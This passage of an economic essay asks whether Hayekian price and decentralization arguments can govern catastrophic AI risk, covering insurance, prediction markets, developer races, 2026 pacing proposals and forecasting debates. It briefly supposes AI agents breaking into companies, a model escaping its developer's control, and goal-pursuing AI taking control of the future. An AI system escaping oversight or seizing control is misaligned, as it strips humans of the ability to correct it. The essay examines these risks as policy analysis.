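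Even when a policy pays, the price signal may reach the wrong company. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Stewarts, uses the Hugging Face attack as a test case. A typical cyber policy might well cover the victim, since it pays for unauthorized access regardless of who or what is responsible, but the developer's own cyber policy would not automatically cover its liability. Unless the victim's insurer recovers the money from the developer, the attack could raise premiums for companies like Hugging Face and leave OpenAI's unchanged.

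Insurers rely on only a few customers having a bad year at the same time, so many simultaneous losses are a bigger problem for them than one very large loss. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault in a widely used model that produced thousands of claims at once.

The AI insurance market may mature. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares it with the market for cyber insurance, where general policies first covered the risk implicitly, then excluded it, and specialized policies followed. But cyber insurers had years of break-ins to learn from. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a generally hopeful paper, accepts that no commercial insurer can cover risks to human existence.

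*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* therefore proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums that reflect their risk. The paper predicts that this would lead to less litigation than Weil's punitive damages and make it clearer to developers what to fix. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites nuclear power as a precedent. American reactor operators buy private insurance for the first layer of damage. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all of them contribute, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

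A government that set such premiums would be setting prices much as Lange's planning board was meant to, but without shortages or surpluses of goods such as steel to show when a price was wrong. If it charged too little for the risk of catastrophe, it might not discover the mistake until a catastrophe happened, perhaps decades later.

### Betting on the end of the world

Prediction markets are another way to combine scattered knowledge into a price. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if some event happens, and a price of 30 cents suggests that they think it has about a 30% chance. This fails for extinction because a trader who correctly bets on it will not be alive to collect, so the contract is worth nothing however likely extinction is.

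People can bet on the end of the world if the person betting against it pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. A reader pointed out at Econlib (2017) that the value of the bet also depends on interest rates and on whether anyone remembers to settle it. If Caplan could earn 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, the bet is good for him as long as he puts the chance of doom below about 35%. If he could earn 5%, that threshold falls to about 6%. The terms of the bet therefore reveal little about what either man believes.

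Extinction can also distort the prices of contracts on other events. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* illustrates this with a die. A contract pays $1 if the die shows four, five or six, but a one cancels the contract and refunds everyone. The chance of winning is one half, but traders should pay 60 cents, because three of the five rolls that don't cancel the contract win. In the same way, traders who bet on whether a dangerous model will make its developer rich can ignore any future in which the model kills them.

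The economist Robin Hanson wanted something that people could trade now and that would keep its value until shortly before a disaster, and in *Refuge Markets* he suggests tickets to a shelter. If traders grow more afraid of a disaster, they will pay more for a ticket. A ticket may also cost more because the shelter is somewhere pleasant, so in *Compare Refuge, Resort* he compares its price with that of a ticket to a resort. This might work for an engineered pathogen. But *Bets on an Extreme Future* argues that a ticket helps only if the shelter protects people, the holder has time to reach it, and the guards still honour the ticket. A shelter may be little use against an AI system that is trying to find the people inside.

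*Futarchy xrisks and near misses* identifies a deeper problem. Markets do little to discipline people who are irrational about such risks. People who greatly overestimate the danger lose money every year on shelter tickets, while those who greatly underestimate it make money until the disaster happens, when it is too late for other traders to learn from their mistake.

Traders can bet on nearer events without these difficulties. They could forecast how many companies AI agents will hack next year, how much insurers will pay in AI claims, or whether testers will find that a new model helps a novice make a pathogen. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they will presumably know more. All of these contracts can pay out, so traders lose money when they are wrong, and prices become more accurate. But no contract pays out on what twenty hacked companies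 imply about the chance of extinction, so someone still has to judge that.

### When a poor price is good enough

Hayek insisted on comparing competition with methods people could actually use, and a defender of premise 4 can do the same here. Regulators have no record of catastrophes to work from either. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, describes catastrophic risk in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) as a case of Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can specify the probabilities as an insurer normally would. If everyone is guessing, a price set by people who lose money when they guess badly may still be better than a regulator's guess. Weil (2024) draws a similar conclusion about liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation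 arrives, but Weil replies that liability deals directly with the central problem.

The reply is convincing for harms that happen often, that victims can trace to a cause and that the responsible company can pay for. Misdirected payments, harmful advice from a chatbot, crashes by self-driving cars and small break-ins by agents fit this description fairly well. Insurers' first prices will be crude, but they will improve with each claim, and an insurer that charges too little will lose money within a few years. A regulator who tried to write a rule for each of these uses of AI would know much less about them than the firms involved.

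The argument for private insurance is less convincing for a fault in a model that thousands of companies use. Insurers may learn from smaller failures, but none could pay all the claims from such a fault. Private insurers might set the premiums and cover the first losses, with government backing, as in nuclear power.

The reply fails for engineered pandemics or an AI system that nobody can control. Hayek defended imperfect prices by arguing that they at least move people in the right direction. A price that depends on what a developer can pay has a known downward bias, because it leaves out any harm above that amount. In the example it is a hundred times too low. An official who underestimated the expected harm tenfold would still arrive at $5 billion a year, ten times the developer's figure. An official who overestimated it tenfold might block a model that would have helped cure diseases,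 and there could be no evidence for years of which mistake she had made.

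## Harms that fall on outsiders, and how a regulator can act on limited knowledge

Even if an official correctly estimated the expected harm from a new AI model and every developer believed her figure, the developers might do very little about it, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision an externality. A factory owner may know exactly how much her smoke costs the laundry next door, but she has no reason to burn cleaner coal if the laundry bears that cost.

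Better forecasts and insurance data would not help with this, just as news of a tin shortage would not lead a cannery to use less tin if the price stayed the same.

### Two developers who would both prefer to slow down

Imagine that two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to spend another six months on safety before training a new model. The amounts in the table are illustrative and in billions of dollars.

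| A's choice | B's choice | A earns | B earns | Expected harm to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Slow | Fast | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Fast | Slow | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Fast | Fast | 1 | 1 | 20 |

Whatever B does, A earns a billion more by going fast. If B goes slowly, A earns 4 billion instead of 3 billion, because it takes some of B's customers. If B goes fast, A earns 1 billion instead of nothing. B faces the same choice, so both go fast and earn 1 billion each, although each would have earned 3 billion if both had gone slowly. Neither lacks any information. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the AI companies.

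Caution is partly a public good here. If A slows down while B keeps going fast, A loses a billion and B gains three billion. Some of B's gain comes from winning A's customers, but some comes from a lower risk of an accident at A that would damage the whole industry. B gets that protection without slowing down itself.

The two developers could end their race by signing a binding agreement. Outsiders would then be safer too, but only because the developers' interests happened to match theirs. If the market were so profitable that each developer earned 5 when both went fast, neither would want to sign, and everyone else would still face $20 billion of expected harm.

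Developers who deal with each other repeatedly may be able to agree on a slower pace without a contract. Suppose each of two developers goes slowly as long as the other does, and goes fast for good after one betrayal. A cheat gains one billion now and loses two billion in every later round, so cheating brings no net gain if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. This works only if each developer can see what the other is doing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic's November delay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. Developers must also expect later rounds to matter, and they might not if AI systems become good enough to build their successors, because one round could then settle the race.

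### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to stop developing a model if tests showed that the model might cross certain danger thresholds. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy is nonbinding, and Anthropic said that the old one could hinder its ability to compete, according to CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026).

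In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers said in an open letter that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (the letter is reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Leo Gao of OpenAI did call for a slowdown, comparing the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and saying that survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

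In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the industry's best-known appeal for coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He blamed commercial incentives for "a race to the bottom". He said Anthropic would admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but limits on the speed of progress would need agreement among developers in democratic countries, and then with authoritarian governments. He warned that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would require government support.

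The pattern has continued since October. On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which set out five principles for legislation. One would have Congress make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report, links the difference to pressure from investors and the race. Anthropic is behaving much as the table predicts, since the delay it recommends for everyone is at least four times as long as the one it accepts alone.

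On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had no new law, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reproduces an Axios article. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, may be more willing to pass one, although President Trump could veto it.

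Developers do sometimes slow down alone, though in the table they never do. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Investors did not obviously punish the November delay, either. Tech Trenches notes that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though an index provider was adding the stock that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise.

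Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread without anyone ordering them, an explanation that a Hayekian might like. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in it. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

This probably works for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy, such as publishing a risk analysis. A company loses much more from a three-month wait if its competitors don't wait too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front to raise other companies' standards, which makes them build faster. Amodei admits this tension. He also wants a law, so he evidently does not think reputation is enough.

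### What Hayek conceded

Hayek accepted that prices fail in cases like these. In the third chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, he notes that some services are impractical to charge for, such as signposts and, in most circumstances, roads. He adds that some owners do damage that nobody can effectively charge to them, such as the harmful effects of deforestation, of some farming methods, and of the smoke and noise of factories. In such cases, he writes, "we must find some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism".

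Hayek accepts more regulation than many people who cite him do. He thinks a law can ban certain poisons, require special precautions in their use, or limit working hours without undermining competition. For him, the only question about such a law is whether its advantages outweigh its disadvantages. But he adds that the need for direct regulation in some places is no reason to suppress competition where it can work.

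A follower of Hayek therefore can't reject a rule against dangerous AI models merely because it comes from a government. The harm from an engineered pathogen spreads well beyond the developer's customers, just as factory smoke spreads to the neighbors. But Hayek's concession doesn't solve the knowledge problem. An authority that limits smoke must still decide how much to allow, and the factory's owner knows far better than any inspector what cleaner coal would cost.

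### Coase's bargain

Coase, whose theory of the firm explained why companies give orders, thought economists were too quick to call for an authority. *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) argues that harm of this kind runs in both directions. If a factory's smoke harms a laundry, banning the smoke harms the factory, and the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

One of his examples is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land. A third steer would trample $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher liable, the steer costs him $3 in damages. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to keep the steer, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. Either way, he keeps it only if it is worth more than $3 to him. The law determines who pays whom, but the neighbours use what they know of their own businesses to settle whether he keeps the steer, so no official has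 to know anything about cattle or crops.

Coase said explicitly that this result depends on bargaining being free. Bargaining among billions of people would be impossibly expensive. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 billion and is worth $5 to each of eight billion people, or $40 billion in total. If the developer has the right to impose the risk, the public must pay it to adopt the safeguard. Finding people and collecting the money might cost more than $5 each, and each person would do better to let the others pay, since one contribution makes no difference. Other companies could then threaten to build the same model and ask for money too. If the public has the right to refuse, the developer needs everyone's consent, and any one person can refuse until paid a huge sum. Children and people not yet born can't agree to a bargain at all.

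Coase thought that government regulation could help when a problem affects many people, and he gave smoke as a typical example. He also warned that a fallible administration that faces political pressure and no competition would not always choose regulations that help.

Bargaining looks more promising among the developers, since there are only a few of them. American competition law is an obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back a product look like a cartel. According to a note by Amee Vanderpool, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, claiming that the friendly responses of the companies' leaders to Amodei's first essay amounted to an illegal deal to slow AI down and give paying subscribers less for their money. Developers have asked for an exemption from competition law, which Hanley and Rao (2026) call a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI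 Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a pact to slow down could protect profits as well as people. Outsiders would have no part in the negotiations, and the developers would choose the speed that suited them.

### A price or a fixed limit

A regulator that has to act will know less about the developers' costs than they do. This hardly matters in the payoff table, where a $2 billion charge for going fast would make both developers go slowly. The regulator could set that charge without knowing whether the harm to outsiders was $10 billion or $100 billion, as long as it was sure that going fast was worth less than $2 billion extra to each developer. The regulator's ignorance matters more in practice, because a developer can choose among many degrees of caution.

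The American economist Martin Weitzman analysed this problem in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator can set a price, such as a charge for each ton of pollution, and let firms decide how much to cut, or it can order them to cut a fixed amount. If it knew every firm's costs, it could work out how much firms would cut at each price, and the two methods would produce the same result. Weitzman asked which method works better when firms know their costs and the regulator has to guess.

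Amodei wants Congress to impose a fixed delay of 60 to 90 days. The alternative would be to charge a developer a fee for every week its delay fell short of, say, half a year. The fee would make use of what Hayek's "man on the spot" knows, since a developer that can give its staff other work for a while will wait longer, and one for which delay is very expensive will pay the fee and go ahead.

Weitzman's formula for comparing the two is

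Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Δ is the expected net benefit to society from the best price minus that from the best fixed amount, so a positive Δ favours the price. σ² is the variance, or average squared error, of the regulator's estimate of the cost of one more unit. C″ is positive and measures how fast the cost of an extra unit rises as firms do more. B″ measures how fast the benefit of an extra unit changes, and is usually negative because the first weeks of study find the most obvious faults.

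Take weeks as the unit and billions of dollars as the money, with σ² = 4 and C″ = 2. The regulator's guess about the cost of another week is typically wrong by $2 billion, and each week costs $2 billion more than the one before. Suppose first that B″ = −1, so that each week is worth $1 billion less than the one before:

Δ = 4 × (−1 + 2) / (2 × 2²) = +0.5

The fee is better by half a billion dollars on average. Now suppose that B″ = −10:

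Δ = 4 × (−10 + 2) / (2 × 2²) = −4

The fixed wait is now better by $4 billion.

Developers who face a fee wait one week less when a week turns out to cost $2 billion more than the regulator expected, and one week more when it costs $2 billion less than expected. This flexibility saves $1 billion on average, whatever B″ is. But it also makes the length of the wait unpredictable, and losing a week does more harm than gaining one does good. This unpredictability costs $0.5 billion on average when B″ is −1, and $5 billion when it is −10.

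A catastrophe threshold makes B″ large in magnitude. Suppose testers need eight weeks to find a fault that would let a model escape its developer's control. The eighth week is then extremely valuable, while a ninth adds almost nothing. If the regulator charged a fee but underestimated the cost of waiting, developers would stop after seven weeks and miss the fault. Under a rule requiring eight weeks, they would test for all eight even if the regulator had badly misjudged the cost.

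Greater uncertainty about firms' costs (a larger σ²) increases the magnitude of the formula's result but does not change its sign, so when B″ is −10, a regulator who knows less about costs has more reason to prefer a fixed limit. The formula does not support the inference, often drawn from Hayek, that the less a regulator knows about firms, the more it should leave to prices.

Catastrophic risk also differs from smoke in how separate firms' contributions combine. If one factory can't cut its smoke cheaply, it makes sense for another to cut more, because the harm to the town depends on the total. But if any one AI developer could cause the disaster, extra caution at one company doesn't make up for haste at another. A fee would let the developer with the most to gain from haste wait the least, which is a reason to set a minimum that every developer has to meet.

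To apply the model, however, the regulator must know σ², B″ and C″, and enough about average costs and benefits to choose a sensible fee or limit. It must be able to check how long each developer waited and what the developer did while waiting. The formula also treats errors about costs as unrelated to errors about benefits, which may be wrong for AI, because a more capable AI system could be both more expensive to leave idle and more dangerous to use.

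Most importantly, the regulator needs some idea of where the threshold lies. Suppose the fault could take anywhere from four to fourteen weeks to find, with every point in that range equally likely. Each extra week within the range then removes the same amount of danger, a tenth of the total, so B″ is zero, Δ is +1, and the fee is better again. The usual argument that catastrophes call for fixed limits therefore holds only if someone knows roughly where the danger begins.

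Many of the people with the relevant knowledge work for the developers or test their models, so the regulator still faces a smaller version of Hayek's problem. It has to learn one kind of fact about models, which testers can report, and does not need a full account of every company's costs. Anthropic's 14-day wait may help. Amodei describes it as an experiment and says that Anthropic may lengthen it. The company could record which faults its staff find in the second week that they missed in the first.

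A regulator can also combine the two methods by setting a required minimum and putting a price on the risk that remains. Amodei's essay proposes something close to this. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued, and that liability alone can't ensure safety.

### Officials with interests of their own

Weitzman assumes a regulator who means well but has limited knowledge. Public choice, a school of economics that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed in the 1960s, assumes that officials pursue their own interests as other people do. They may want larger budgets, a quiet life or a job in the industry. On this view, a market's failure does not justify handing the problem to a regulator who may fail worse. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes this argument against Amodei in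 Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), complaining that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who could shut it down.

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a critical Korean article on Amodei's proposal, Sacks says the company's lobbyists want the law to cover every model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Frontier models use about a hundred times as many, so a threshold of 10²⁷ would still cover the leading models. Sacks thinks the lower threshold would impose all the duties of a large developer on a start-up that adapted a freely available model of that size. Safety advocates usually answer, according to Ya Libnan, that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards.

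A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma and a company trying to crush its rivals would both ask for a law that binds everyone, so the details of the law are better evidence of Anthropic's motives than the request itself. Audits and paperwork cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, and Sacks's objection to them is serious. A waiting period for new frontier models would delay the leading developers most, and would not delay a start-up that only adapts an existing model. A leader that feared being overtaken might still welcome it. OhmyNews observes that Amodei's second essay appeared just after Google's Gemini 4 models had begun to catch up.

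Self-interest can make officials too strict or too lax. If people blame an agency for a disaster but never for a medicine that arrives two years late, its staff will tend to forbid too much. A president who wants his country to win a race will tend to regulate too lightly. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". For most of the autumn, the American companies asked for more regulation than their government wanted to impose.

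The same suspicion applies to the companies, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Since neither side deserves much trust, the law should leave both little discretion. If the law requires a 60-day wait, a court or a journalist can check whether the agency enforced it. Amodei would also let a qualified agency extend the wait. Le Pogam's objection applies most strongly to that power, because an official could use it to favour one company over another.

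James Broughel raises a related problem in *Rules for Robots*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Costs and benefits are difficult to compare when the benefit is survival, because almost any cost seems worth paying for a small chance of saving humanity. An official who accepts this reasoning could justify banning anything. Broughel suggests that regulators first settle on the outcome they want to prevent, then compare the costs of different ways to prevent it. They would then at least have to explain why they chose a ban when a cheaper precaution would have worked.

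### Rivals abroad

A national law can stop American developers from racing each other, but it does not stop the race between countries. A and B in the payoff table could also be the United States and China. Broughel doubts that a global agreement would solve this, and he draws on the debate over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Following Fred Smith, the founder of his institute, he asks whether the danger is real, how large it is, and whether politics can deal with it at a reasonable cost. A pause might increase the danger by restraining well-meaning developers while North Korea or a group of hackers carried on. He points out that the United States never joined the Kyoto treaty but still roughly met the target it would have had.

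Broughel prefers resilience to preventive regulation. A society becomes resilient by growing rich and adaptable enough to cope with whatever happens. He finds that resilience does better in four of his eight scenarios and that prevention is never clearly better. But counting scenarios doesn't account for how likely each one is or how many people would die in it. Wealth also doesn't help people who die, and Broughel accepts that extreme measures can make sense when a risk is existential.

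His Kyoto example is less encouraging than it looks. American emissions fell partly because natural gas became cheaper than coal and power companies switched to save money. Developers have no comparable incentive to delay a model. Still, the example shows that a treaty isn't always necessary. A technique that made AI both safer and cheaper would spread without one.

His doubts about agreement have held up better. In September the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has since endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Governments could easily sign such a principle, but it would do little until they agreed on how to check one another's training runs.

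The United States has some room to act first. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. That lead is long enough for one or two waits of 60 to 90 days, but not for one with every new model unless China waited too. Better protection for model weights would help even without an international agreement, because it would make American models harder for the thieves Broughel worries about to steal.

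## Whether ignorance of the future favours decentralization

Making developers wait before each new model makes sense only if the next models might be dangerous, and that depends partly on what AI will do over the next five or ten years. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can know this. He extends Hayek's argument from planning to forecasting. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, the reasoning goes, nobody can steer them.

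### Cowen's inner Hayekian

Cowen wrote his essay for his blog, Marginal Revolution, in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. He argues that most Americans are badly prepared for AI because they have never experienced serious physical danger or radical technological change.

Cowen's main example is the printing press. Early on, people had little idea what it would change. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also helped bring about Europe's religious wars and spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen would still choose it. He thinks the first people to use fossil fuels knew just as little about what would follow, and that anyone who judged fire by its dangers could have made a good case for banning it.

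He concludes that the right response to predictions of AI catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely. He also suggests that people who argue about the subject become gloomier because destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to see how everything would fit together in a future that goes well. At some point, he writes, "your inner Hayekian" has to pull you away from such fears.

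This is a fair point about how people imagine the future, since someone who heard that a tin mine had failed would more easily picture empty shelves than glass jars. But Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the cannery's managers because they knew something the ministry did not. No engineer or shopkeeper has comparable knowledge of what AI will do to society by 2050. If nobody has that knowledge, there is no "man on the spot" to defer to, and a Hayekian has to rely on the claim that people will discover things by trying them.

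Cowen supports research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and has funded some of it. He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the calm of recent decades is ending anyway. He thinks people might as well get the benefits of AI, including help with other threats to human survival and a longer period of American leadership.

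### What Cowen says in 2026

Cowen's practical advice has not changed. In March 2026 he argued in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* that the government should not slow AI down, because America's enemies would not slow down. That summer he answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI.

He has become more willing to make predictions, though. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he forecast that the less productive parts of the economy, many of them run or subsidized by government, would be slow to adopt AI. In May 2026 he told a conference that "AI will not bring mass unemployment" (Fortune, 2026). His essay allowed that people can make imperfect short-term predictions, so these forecasts are compatible with it if they count as short-term.

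Cowen's view of the larger danger is harder to reconcile with agnosticism. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026), he challenged people who fear AI to buy puts, options that pay off when share prices fall. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that AI would most likely enrich the economy but might kill everyone, so a bet against the market would probably lose money and would be pointless if everyone died. Cowen replied that most bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which the puts would pay out. He suspects that worriers don't buy them because they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all", which he calls "words to live by".

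Yglesias (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. People worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and it paid off. People who fear powerful AI and people who welcome it both expect it to be powerful, so their portfolios may look the same. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* adds that the evidence on AI threats is too thin for anyone to quantify them well. Cowen said something similar in 2023, and it makes a market test of people's fears less informative than he now suggests.

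Noah Smith, by contrast, writes in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he worries much more about AI killing people than he did three years earlier.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Not knowing what it was going to do should not reassure anyone.

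Alexander looks for a better argument in Cowen's essay and considers three. One is that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, which suggests that it will survive AI. Alexander replies that history also supports the opposite prediction, because more intelligent species of human ancestor replaced earlier ones about a dozen times. His prehistory is rough, but he uses it only to show that the answer depends on which comparison one picks.

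Another argument is that extinction is one possibility among a hundred and so has a 1% chance. By that method, the estimated danger from the starship would fall whenever someone thought of another reason for its visit, such as that the aliens might want to buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. The last argument is that nobody has proved the danger. Alexander compares this with doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

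Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%. He also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance, but this rule has the same flaw as counting scenarios. "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes very little" can't each have a 50% chance. Ignorance alone doesn't justify a low probability or a high one, so it is also a problem for people who are nearly certain of doom.

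In his reply to Cowen, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him about almost every earlier technology but makes an exception for AI that is more intelligent than people, because it would be more than a tool. He also argues that a prediction can be useful without being detailed. Someone who watched the first humans control fire could not have described a modern city, but might have guessed that humans would come to dominate other animals. Mowshowitz similarly expects that systems which think faster than people, copy themselves and pursue goals will take control of the future one way or another. If such AI is inevitable, he would work on making it safe first.

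Hayek's own theory makes general predictions of this kind. It can predict that users will economize on tin when it becomes scarce, but not which cannery will switch to glass. Mowshowitz's prediction about AI still needs evidence, though. He relies partly on the idea that most possible minds, or most possible arrangements of matter, would be worthless to humans. But developers train models to behave well toward people rather than picking minds at random, so the danger depends on how reliably that training works in models more capable than today's.

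In 2026, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, made a claim like Cowen's. He told Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that he ranks extinction by AI with the possibility of aliens landing tomorrow. The comparison is weak, because several companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people and nobody has seen any aliens. Kaplan also says the probability appears fairly low, which is itself a forecast. He is more concerned about biological warfare, though AI could make that danger worse too.

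### Forecasts, plans and precautions

Cowen's argument involves three claims that are easy to confuse with one another: that detailed forecasts about AI fail, that detailed plans for it fail, and that precautions against catastrophe are unjustified.

Plans that depend on a forecast fail when the forecast does. If Congress had passed a law in 2023 that dealt only with what chatbots may say, it would have done little about the agents that broke into companies in 2026. But some plans don't require a detailed forecast, just as a town can build a fire station without knowing which house will burn.

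Plans can also fail when the forecasts behind them are correct. A ministry might correctly predict that demand for glass jars will double and still not know which glassworks has a furnace to spare. Hayek objected that planners lack this kind of local knowledge, and his objection doesn't depend on ignorance of the future.

Precaution can be justified despite either kind of failure. People keep fire extinguishers because they can't predict fires. At the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, biologists discussed the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms. They didn't know whether the results would be dangerous, so they recommended stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier and the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They could do this without predicting the biotechnology industry. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down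 AI Research* credits the conference with keeping research from getting ahead of what scientists understood about the risks, but warns that scientific rivals sometimes hold back while commercial ones rarely do.

One can doubt forecasts of AI catastrophe and still want safeguards. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written for Breakthrough Journal by two longtime critics of environmental predictions of catastrophe, is sceptical of attempts to put a probability on AI doom. It nevertheless calls for developers and governments to deal with the real risks of AI, and expects the necessary measures to be less sweeping than either side of the debate supposes. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, likewise treats forecasting risk and restraining development as separate abilities that a society needs. A society that forecasts badly may have more need of the ability to restrain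 development.

Ignorance is also a reason to find out more. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

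Anyone arguing against a precaution therefore has to show that its drawbacks are too great. Cowen gives reasons of this kind, but they are also forecasts. He expects China to continue if America stops, and he expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad. If agnosticism rules out predictions of disaster, it should also rule out these forecasts.

Ignorance does not justify every precaution either. Suppose other dangers that AI could eliminate, such as natural pandemics, carry a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. A one-year delay then makes extinction less likely only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. Cowen is right that waiting has risks, but he would have to compare them with the risk that waiting avoids.

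His essay also leaves open who should be in charge. A government that accepted all of it could merge the developers into one project and go ahead with AI on everyone's behalf. Ignorance of the future favours decentralization only if one also assumes that many people trying different things will find out what works.

### When trial and error teaches

Premise 5 of the Hayekian argument is that separate actors' mistakes are survivable and that someone corrects them. People learn by trial and error only if somebody survives the error and recognizes it. Decentralization increases the number of trials, but how much anyone learns from them depends on the kind of harm the errors cause.

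With a faulty product, both conditions usually hold. According to Homeland Security Newswire, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The crashes were impossible to miss, investigators traced them largely to flight-control software, and airlines had other planes to fly. Having several regulators also helped, since China's grounded the plane two days before America's did. An AI agent that sends payments to the wrong account is a much milder example. If a hundred firms try different agents, some will lose money, and the rest can learn which ones to avoid.

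Fossil fuels, Cowen's own example, caused harm slowly. A mill owner who switched to coal in 1800 could see that it paid, but could not see that it would warm the climate, and he could not have learned this from the thousands of other mill owners who made the same choice. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees. He got the direction right long before anyone could have described the consequences, though he thought a warmer climate would be pleasant. Decentralized decisions spread the use of coal for another century without correcting the mistake.

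Decentralization helps with slow harms if people make different choices that someone can compare. If some schools let pupils write everything with AI and others don't, researchers could find out in ten years which pupils write better, though many of the pupils would have left school by then. Researchers couldn't make this comparison if every school had adopted the same AI tutor.

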